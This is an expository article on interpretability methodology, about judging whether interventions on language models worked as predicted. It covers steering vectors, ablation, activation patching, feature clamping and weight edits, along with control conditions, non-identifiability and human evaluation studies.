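# Judging whether an intervention on a language model worked as the theory predicts

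## Interventions on a model and what it means for one to work

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into steps: researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. Many of the tests are interventions, in which a researcher deliberately changes a model's internal values or weights to see how its behaviour changes. If a part does what the researcher thinks it does, changing it should alter the output in a way she can predict.

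Intervening on a model is often easy, but judging whether its output changed as predicted is harder, because that requires deciding what counts as the predicted behaviour and what else could have produced it.

### How activations pass through a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations for that piece of text. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one token roughly like this:

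hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Layer l receives the vector hₗ₋₁ from the layer below. Its attention part adds aₗ, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP part (a small network that works on one token position at a time) adds mₗ. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

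Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In their account, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This is why an intervention at a middle layer can affect the output. A vector a researcher adds at layer 15 reaches layer 16 and everything after it exactly as if layer 15 had added it.

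### The main interventions

Suppose a researcher proposes that a language model represents formality as a direction, v, in its layer-15 activations, and that later layers use this direction when the model chooses between "Hey" and "Dear Dr Osei". To find v, she runs the model on 200 formal emails and 200 informal ones, averages the layer-15 activations over each set, and subtracts the informal average from the formal one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call this method difference-in-means in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. An earlier method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two contrasting prompts and subtracts the activations on one from those on the other.

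Steering means adding the vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer for one token, v is the steering vector, and α (alpha) is the steering strength, a number that scales v. The altered activation, h′, goes on to the next layer. A positive α should push the text towards formality and a negative one away from it. In a toy case with three numbers instead of several thousand, h = (0.5, 1.0, 1.0), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 2 give h′ = (1.7, 1.0, 2.6).

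The formula leaves the researcher to pick the layer, the tokens to alter (the prompt, the reply or both) and the size of α. Theory rarely supplies a value for α, so people try several and keep the one that gives the best output. Wu and colleagues choose α on half of their test instructions and score the chosen value on the other half.

Ablation removes something instead. A researcher can set a component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. She can also ablate a single direction v by computing how much of v the activation contains and subtracting that amount. The toy h contains 1.1 of v (the sum of the products of their matching entries), so ablation leaves (−0.16, 1.0, 0.12), which contains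 none of v.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, say, one layer's output with the saved version. The experimenter then checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the patch carries over only what differs between them. For formality, the pair might be "Write to the ambassador about the broken gate" and "Write to your brother about the broken gate". Patching the ambassador activations into the brother run tests whether they are sufficient to produce formal writing. Patching the brother activations into the ambassador run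 tests whether formal writing needs the activations that were overwritten, and neither result implies the other.

In clamping, the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active parts out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the rebuilt activation as a sum:

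x̂ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each w is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token (zero for nearly all directions), and b is a constant. The directions are the SAE's features, and a person or a model usually labels each one in words after looking at texts where it is active. Clamping a feature means holding its f at a chosen value whatever the text, for instance at five times the highest value it reaches on its own. This brings the feature to the same level on every token, unlike steering with αv, which shifts every activation by the same amount.

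All of these changes last only until the run ends, whereas an edit to the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, is permanent. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a key. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, they compute the key for "Space Needle", search for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer, and change the matrix so that this key returns the new value while the other keys return nearly what they did before. The edit for formality could be cruder. If layer 15 has a constant term, adding αv to it makes the steering permanent.

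### Four questions about one result

In the steering example, the researcher asks the model for a note to a colleague about a late report. Without steering, the model writes "Hey, any chance you could send that report over?" With v added, it writes "I would be grateful if you could forward the report at your earliest convenience." Whether the intervention worked depends on which of four questions one is asking.

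The simplest criterion is efficacy, which is whether the target behaviour changed. It did on this prompt, but the researcher would want to see it on many more. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) adds specificity, which is whether only the target changed. Suppose the steered notes are formal but twice as long, and one in ten leaves out the deadline. The intervention is then effective but not specific. The missing deadline is a side effect. Length is harder to classify because formal English tends to run longer, and nobody can count it for or against the researcher unless she has already decided whether it is part of formality. The paper also divides specificity into three kinds, according to what should stay the same. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills. Control specificity covers properties close to the target, which for formality might include politeness.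 Robust specificity covers those same close properties when the prompts are unusual or hostile.

Even if the notes are formal and nothing else that anyone measured has moved, the behaviour may not have changed for the reason the researcher proposed. Three other explanations could produce the same note to the colleague. First, v may be a direction for addressing strangers, which brings formality with it. Second, v may track formality, but the model may not use it without the intervention. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates adding a direction, which shows whether behaviour responds to it, from removing it, which shows whether ordinary behaviour depended on it. Third, α may have been so large that it pushed the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural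 networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an activation can trigger normally inactive pathways that happen to give the expected output.

An intervention is useful only if it improves on a baseline, meaning a simpler way to get the same result. Here the baseline is adding "write formally" to the prompt. If that gives equally formal notes with the deadlines intact, steering has no value as a tool, even if the theory about v is correct. Conversely, a company might use a vector that beats the prompt even if nobody can explain why it works. If steering fails to produce the predicted effect, the theory about the mechanism could still be right, because α may be too small or a later layer may cancel what the researcher added.

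Papers often conflate efficacy, specificity and mechanism. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls a direction "validated" if it reliably changes its own target behaviour, which is efficacy and gives no information about mechanism. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" in a different sense, for whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. Other papers combine the measures in a single score. Wu and colleagues score each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent, then take the harmonic mean, an average that one low score pulls down sharply. A response that scores 1 for fluency and 2 on the other measures gets 1.5, as does a response that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on the others. This is sensible as an overall grade, but it combines efficacy with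 part of specificity, and readers can't recover either from the total.

Inferring a mechanism from an intervention's success is the step that needs the most scrutiny. Templeton and colleagues take the success of clamping features as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses those features. Li and colleagues hold that a direction can reliably alter behaviour while mixing several correlated properties, so success alone doesn't show which of them it represents. Their reasoning is correct, though an effect that closely fits a label is still some evidence for that label.

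### From theory to measured result

Between the idea that a model represents formality and a number in a results table lie several steps. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such a sequence a derivation chain. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, use his term to argue that psychologists often rush to the last link while the earlier ones are weak. For the formality example the chain looks like this:

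| Link | In the example | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Formality is a register: titles, full forms, no slang | Readers mean different things by it, or it overlaps almost wholly with politeness |
| Theory | Layer 15 represents formality along one direction, and later layers use it | The model spreads formality over many directions |
| Vector | v is the difference between average activations on formal and informal emails | The formal emails were also longer, or mostly about law |
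| Intervention | Adding αv raises formality and leaves the rest alone | α is too weak, or it produces an activation unlike any ordinary one |
| Conditions | The effect should appear in English emails from this model | The test prompts lie outside what the theory covers |
| Measure | Each note gets a formality score from 1 to 7 | The score rises with length |
| Verdict | Success means a rise of at least one point | Someone picks the threshold after seeing the scores |

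Preregistration addresses the last row by creating a dated record of the prediction and the criterion before anyone sees the data. The intervention row is easier to overlook. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) distinguishes the action that someone takes in the world, the causal model, and the interpretation that connects the two. If a researcher's action is to add αv at layer 15, she needs an argument that this amounts to the intervention in her causal model, "raise formality and nothing else."

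If the formality score fails to rise, the fault may lie in any row of the table, not just the theory. A rise is also less informative than it seems, because errors can combine to produce one. Suppose the formal emails were longer than the informal ones and the score increases with length. Then v makes the notes longer, the score rises, and the experiment counts as a success even though formality played no part in the result. A control such as a random direction of equal size would not expose the mistake, because a random direction has no particular tendency to lengthen the notes, so v would still raise the score much more.

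Researchers mostly measure an intervention's effect with human judgments, judge models or task scores. For human judgments, people read the outputs and rate them or choose the better of two. A judge model is another language model that scores or classifies the outputs according to written instructions. A task score is the number of correct answers, or some other result a program can compute, on a fixed set of problems.

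### Manipulation checks and construct validity

Psychologists have long studied causes that they cannot manipulate directly, such as anxiety. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a classic experiment on whether anxiety makes people seek company. A stern man in a white coat tells participants to expect electric shocks. They fill in an anxiety scale, then say whether they would rather wait alone or with others. The anxiety scale is the manipulation check, which tests whether the treatment changed the inner state that the experimenter wanted to change. A check can also cover states that the treatment should not have changed, since a sad film may also make viewers hostile towards whoever showed it to them.

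The equivalent check for v needs a sign of formality that does not come from v. For example, the researcher could train a classifier on the model's activations for formal and informal speeches, and apply it at layer 25 while she steers at layer 15 on emails. Measuring how much of v the activation contains after steering would only confirm that the code ran. In the toy case that amount goes from 1.1 to 3.1, but any direction of length one would show the same increase with an α of 2. The formality of the note can't serve as the check either, because it is the outcome.

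Manipulation checks are easier to do on models than on people. Hauser and colleagues object to them mainly because asking participants about their anxiety may change what they do next. Recording a model's activations doesn't change the run, though asking the model in the prompt how formal it is being would. Hauser and colleagues' other objection, that a check cannot rule out an unmeasured variable that rises and falls with the measured one, applies fully to models. If the speeches in the classifier's training set differ in length as the emails did, the check will pass because of length rather than formality.

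Construct validity is the question of whether a measure captures what it is named after. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting the correlation needs no further justification, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations predict different things, so experiments can help distinguish them. If the test measures ambition, results should change when the threat is to the students' money instead of their grades.

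In the steering experiment, the question applies to both the formality score and the vector. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same distinction for psychological experiments on language models, where a manipulation can change the output without engaging the process it was meant to represent.

Li and colleagues sort the evidence about a direction into four kinds, which are easy to apply to v. Convergent evidence would be that a v computed from emails also separates formal from informal speeches or text messages. Discriminant evidence would be that the amount of v stays the same when only the length or topic of a text changes. Nomological evidence would be that v is related to the other things the theory connects with formality. For example, v should be higher when the prompt mentions an ambassador than when it mentions a brother, even before the model has written a word. Causal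 evidence, in their sense, requires more than successful steering. When the researcher ablates v in an ordinary run, the letter to the ambassador should start to sound like the one to the brother.

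## What a change in behaviour can prove, and which controls help

Suppose the steered notes are formal on hundreds of prompts and still include their deadlines. This result is consistent with v being the direction the model uses for formality, but other vectors or other routes through the model could have produced the same notes. Controls can rule out some of these alternatives.

### Different vectors, same output

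The layers after layer 15 turn the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, set the probabilities of the next token. For a small change in the activation, the change in the logits is roughly linear, so a matrix J (the Jacobian) describes it:

change in logits ≈ αJv

J has one row for each token and one column for each number in the activation. The null space of J is the set of all vectors that J maps to zero. If n is in the null space, then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n gives the same logits as steering with v.

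Take the toy activation with three numbers again, and a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Row of J | First number | Second number | Third number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dear" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Hey" | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 1, the logit for "Dear" rises by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the logit for "Hey" falls by 1.4. Adding n = (1, 0, −1) changes neither logit, because its first and third numbers cancel in both rows. So v + n = (1.6, 0, −0.2) has the same effect on the logits as v, and so does v + 5n = (5.6, 0, −4.2), even though v + 5n is at right angles to v. You can't distinguish these vectors by adding them and observing the output.

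The two vectors do differ when used to measure formality. The toy activation (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) reads 1.1 with v, as before, but −1.4 with v + 5n. A researcher who monitored formality with v + 5n could call a formal text informal, even though the vector steers perfectly.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that behaviour cannot single out a steering vector if J has a null space. J need not have one in a real model, because the vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the activation has numbers, so this has to be checked empirically. They report that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions, but concede that they have not shown that the remaining directions are the ones with no effect on later layers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are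 Looking for?*, searched the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, for a direction that has no effect on any later component, and found none. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have some on another. In real models, then, the result probably holds only approximately, with many directions having little effect but few or none having no effect at all.

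Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a looser version of the claim. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They steered the middle layer on 100 new prompts, once with the trait's vector and once with that vector plus a random direction at right angles to it, and scored the outputs with ready-made text classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random directions per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also extracted a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine between the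 two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions) ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27.

These results are weaker than they look. A direction at right angles to v need not lie in the null space. In the toy case, (0, 1, 0) is at right angles to v but raises the logit for "Hey". When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared logits directly, adding a random vector of the same length as v moved them 54% to 105% as far as v had. So the outputs changed, but the trait scores hardly did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further. In Qwen, the shift from adding a vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing v, but geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because two vectors of equal length at right angles lie √2 times that length apart. In Llama the ratio was lower, at 0.47 to 0.68. In another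 test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. And if two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 yield the same sentiment score, perhaps neither moved it much.

The researcher can't use one formality score to distinguish v from many other vectors. Her steering may be reliable, but its success doesn't show that v is the model's formality direction.

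### Dead salmons and redundant pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists non-identifiability as one of four ways explanations of a network go wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

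That was estimation error, in which the result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction. The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with BERT, an early Google language model, after giving it random weights. It correlates the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, layer by layer and component by component, and finds scattered correlations with p < 0.05. Chance alone produces one of these in every twenty tests on average.

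Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. If the model spreads formality over forty directions, even the best single v will describe it poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as v and v + n did. The remaining failure is claiming something other than what was measured. A researcher who finds that a classifier can read formality from the activations has shown that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Larger samples reduce estimation error, but they can't distinguish v from v + n, because both give the same notes.

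*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes non-identifiability in intervention experiments mainly to overdetermination, where each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the behaviour. Its smallest example has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B that both copy X, and an output Y that is 1 if either unit is 1. To test the theory that A produces the behaviour, a researcher sets B to 0 and finds that Y still equals X on every input. The theory passes, but so would the theories that B produces it and that both do. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which theory is right, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

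A different intervention does settle which units matter. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes Y 1, but Y would have stayed at 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the possibility that only A matters, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

This works because the example has two units and she knows where they are. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them. Even small networks are hard to explain. According to the same paper, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in networks with random weights. When the evidence can't distinguish between explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

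### A patch through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can create the mechanism it appears to reveal. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The third value passes x to the output. The first is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

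Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value. Patching along a direction means measuring each run's component in that direction and adding the difference to the run being patched. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the difference is 4/√2, and adding it along the direction gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in an ordinary run with input 5. The transferred information came from the disconnected value and changed the output through the dormant one, although neither value affects the output in an ordinary run.

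Makelov and colleagues report the same thing in GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the choice of "Mary" to a set of attention heads, some of which signal whether the repeated name came first or second. They had found no significant contribution from the MLP at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP so that patching along it would switch the name. They then measured how far three patches reduced the model's preference for the right name on new sentences, and did the same for a direction in the residual stream:

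| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. All three patches work in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name.

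A successful weight edit at a layer is also poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. Hase and colleagues found that ROME, the fact-editing method described earlier, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without the disconnected part.

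Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train their direction. They apply the same test to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that direction also lies in the null space of the output weights, and patching from 5 into 1 without that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction fails the test. They add that the 46.7% shift changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift large for a single component, since three like it would change the answer.

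The reply is right that removing the disconnected part is not decisive, but it doesn't explain the last row of the table. If that MLP normally passed later layers information about which name came first, patching its whole activation should have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

### When the intervention fails

A failed intervention can mislead too. In the network with units A and B, B is active all along, and ablating A leaves the output unchanged even though A plays a part. Language models can also compensate with components that are normally idle, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues describe this as a source of false negatives, because a later component takes over when an earlier one is removed.

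If ablating A leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model doesn't need A for that behaviour, but it may still ordinarily use A, since later components can compensate when A is missing. To test for this self-repair, a researcher can check whether any later component contributes more when A is removed.

Models can also recover from steering in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 "explain how" prompts and steered every token of each answer towards an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then split each answer wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it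 towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and began a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. Its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models, which came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

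Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to restart its answer, so the model doesn't need to detect the tampering. When McKenzie and colleagues pasted the off-topic opening of a steered answer into an unsteered run, the model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, against 2 to 3% in the matched steered runs. It is less clear how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening supplied, 30.4 after a relevant opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues can't yet explain the rest.

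Restarts at a rate of 3.8% are too rare to hide a strong steering effect. But the study counted only open restarts, and a model could also gradually return to the subject without saying so. Scoring only the whole reply may underestimate the vector's effect on the first few sentences. Steering strength also matters, since restarts were most common just below the calibrated level and stronger steering produced repetitive text.

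### What each control rules out

A control condition is useful against a particular rival explanation. For the formality vector, four common controls work like this:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random direction | Adds a random vector as long as v | Any push of that size makes the notes formal | v stands for length, politeness or something else that goes with formality |
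| Shuffled labels | Recomputes v after dealing the 400 emails into two piles at random | The recipe gives a working vector for any split of these emails | The formal emails differ from the informal ones in some other way |
| Unrelated layer | Adds v where the theory places no formality | v works wherever it enters the model | v works at layer 15 for some reason other than formality |
| Randomised weights | Repeats the search for v in a network with random weights | The finding comes from the input text or the method | The trained model has learned the information but doesn't use it |

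Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues put the typical cosine at about 0.03 in GPT-2 Small. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions had almost no effect on 67 behaviours.

A stricter control uses directions that are already active in the model. McKenzie and colleagues set 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero, which cut successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers. When they instead zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly, the rate was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. This rules out the possibility that losing any 26 similarly active features would have reduced restarts, which a control with random vectors would not have tested.

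Two random piles of emails have nearly the same average activation, so the vector computed from shuffled labels is small, and the researcher has to scale it up to v's magnitude for a fair comparison. Even then, this control can't show whether v's effect comes from the length of the emails or their formality, because shuffling removes both differences. To test that, she needs a control for length, such as a vector computed from long and short emails that are equally formal. If that vector raises the formality score as much as v does, she has no reason to attribute v's effect to formality.

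Intervening at an unrelated layer is a poor control for steering because additions persist in the residual stream, so v may well work at layer 10 even if the theory is right. The control is more informative for single components and weight edits, but such interventions have worked where they should have failed. ROME edits succeed in layers that do not seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than their original one.

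### Networks with random weights

A language model with random weights can't write a formal note, so nobody can steer it towards formality. Researchers use such networks to check the step before the intervention, in which they find a direction, a feature or a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network (k), and computes

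p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p can't fall below about 0.01. With 20 it can still fall just below 0.05, so the test can be cheap.

The paper applies it to BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences. Simple classifiers could predict sentiment from every layer of the trained model much better than guessing, which would normally count as a finding. But no layer did significantly better than the 100 randomised copies, probably because words such as "terrible" already give the sentiment away and random layers pass on enough of that information. These classifiers therefore provide no good evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did better than the copies.

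Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked the same question about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To grade each feature, they had a language model read texts where the feature was active, write a label for it, and use the label to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. Features from the trained and random networks got similar grades in the larger models, but in the smallest, features from the random networks got lower grades. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the grades fell almost to chance, so the grading can detect features with no pattern.

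Most features in random networks responded to only one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A good label therefore shows that a feature is active in a consistent pattern, which can happen even in a random network that just passes its input along. Before clamping a feature labelled "formal register", it would be worth checking that the feature isn't just active on the word "Dear".

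Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, have since randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs on the quality of their labels (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features produces precise, targeted changes in the model.

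The editing result is the most relevant to interventions, because it suggests that an edit can succeed even if the SAE hasn't found the model's own features. But one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Each direction only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, this leaves the baseline a lot of room to learn.

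For circuits, the equivalent of a random direction is a random subnetwork. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with random ones and also devised three stricter tests. A circuit passes the first if it does the task alone as well as the whole model does. It passes the second if, after it is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model. It passes the third if every connection in it matters more than a connection added at random. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed the second and third, one passed only the third, and two, including the circuit for "Mary and John" sentences, passed none. Shi and colleagues still found the discovered circuits to be far from random subnetworks.

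Passing the strict tests means only that the data showed no violation, so passing is easier with a small sample. Even a circuit that passes all three tests may not be unique. In the two-unit network, for example, either unit A alone or unit B alone would pass the first test.

Ruling out the remaining explanations requires assumptions, for instance that a patch activates no dormant pathway or that an SAE has found the model's own features. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers making causal claims should list such assumptions and test at least one. They found no section devoted to assumptions in ten interpretability papers, although six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a second audit of 30 papers, but the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

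## Human judgments

Whichever controls the researcher uses, she still has to find out whether the steered notes are formal. The most direct way is to ask people, though what their answers show depends on the question she asks.

A researcher could show people texts on which an SAE feature is active, together with the label "formal register", and ask how well the label fits. She could have them rate the steered model's notes for formality from 1 to 7. She could show them texts whose activations contain a lot of the vector v, then two new texts, and ask which of the two contains more. Or she could tell them what she thinks v does and ask which of two replies the model will write after she adds v to its activations.

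Rating a label mostly tests whether the explanation is pleasing. People can find "formal register" convincing even if the feature only responds to the word "Dear", because every text on the screen may fit both. Rating steered notes tests efficacy, but it doesn't show why the notes changed. The two prediction tasks test the theory, because the right answer is what the model actually does, and a plausible but false label will lead people to the wrong one. But the rival theories have to predict different options. If the formal reply is also longer, someone who thinks v stands for length will choose it too.

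### How often researchers ask people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the explainable AI papers whose methods had been tested on people. They spent three months with a librarian refining a search of titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints. The search found 18,254 papers that used either the abbreviation XAI or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They then kept only papers in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". They read the 253 that remained and set aside 16 as off topic. In 128 of the other 237 (54%), researchers had tested their method on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

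The 54% is more reliable because people read those papers. The 0.7% depends on the unchecked assumption that none of the roughly 18,000 others included a human study. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". It also left out workshop papers and papers in other languages. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five evaluated with users. The true share could therefore be well above 0.7%, at least at those conferences.

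The figure also does not measure research on interventions. A paper on steering vectors might not contain the phrase "interpretable AI", and a claim about what layer 15 computes can be correct even if no layperson understands it. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific uses of explanations do not need to be tested on ordinary users.

Their criticisms of the 128 studies are more useful here. Thirteen studies did not report how many people took part. Some asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable. Others compared the explanation with an alternative that had obvious grammatical errors. A favourable result from either test provides very little information about the model.

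### Predicting what an image classifier will do

The most careful human experiments predate most work on steering and concern image classifiers. They use methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how well people can tell stimuli apart. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested synthetic images optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Many researchers used these images to explain what a unit detects. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

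In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, the baseline. In a second experiment, 23 participants again did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, so a study that collected only impressions could have produced either result.

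Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention, although on the image rather than inside the network. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one that would still activate the unit strongly. There were 323 crowdsourced participants and more than 12,000 trials. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic examples, and about as often with other kinds of example. With no examples, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering a dog's head matters more than covering the sky. The explanation therefore added about 7 percentage points. If the experiment had compared the results only with the 50% expected from random guessing, the gain would have looked like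 17 points.

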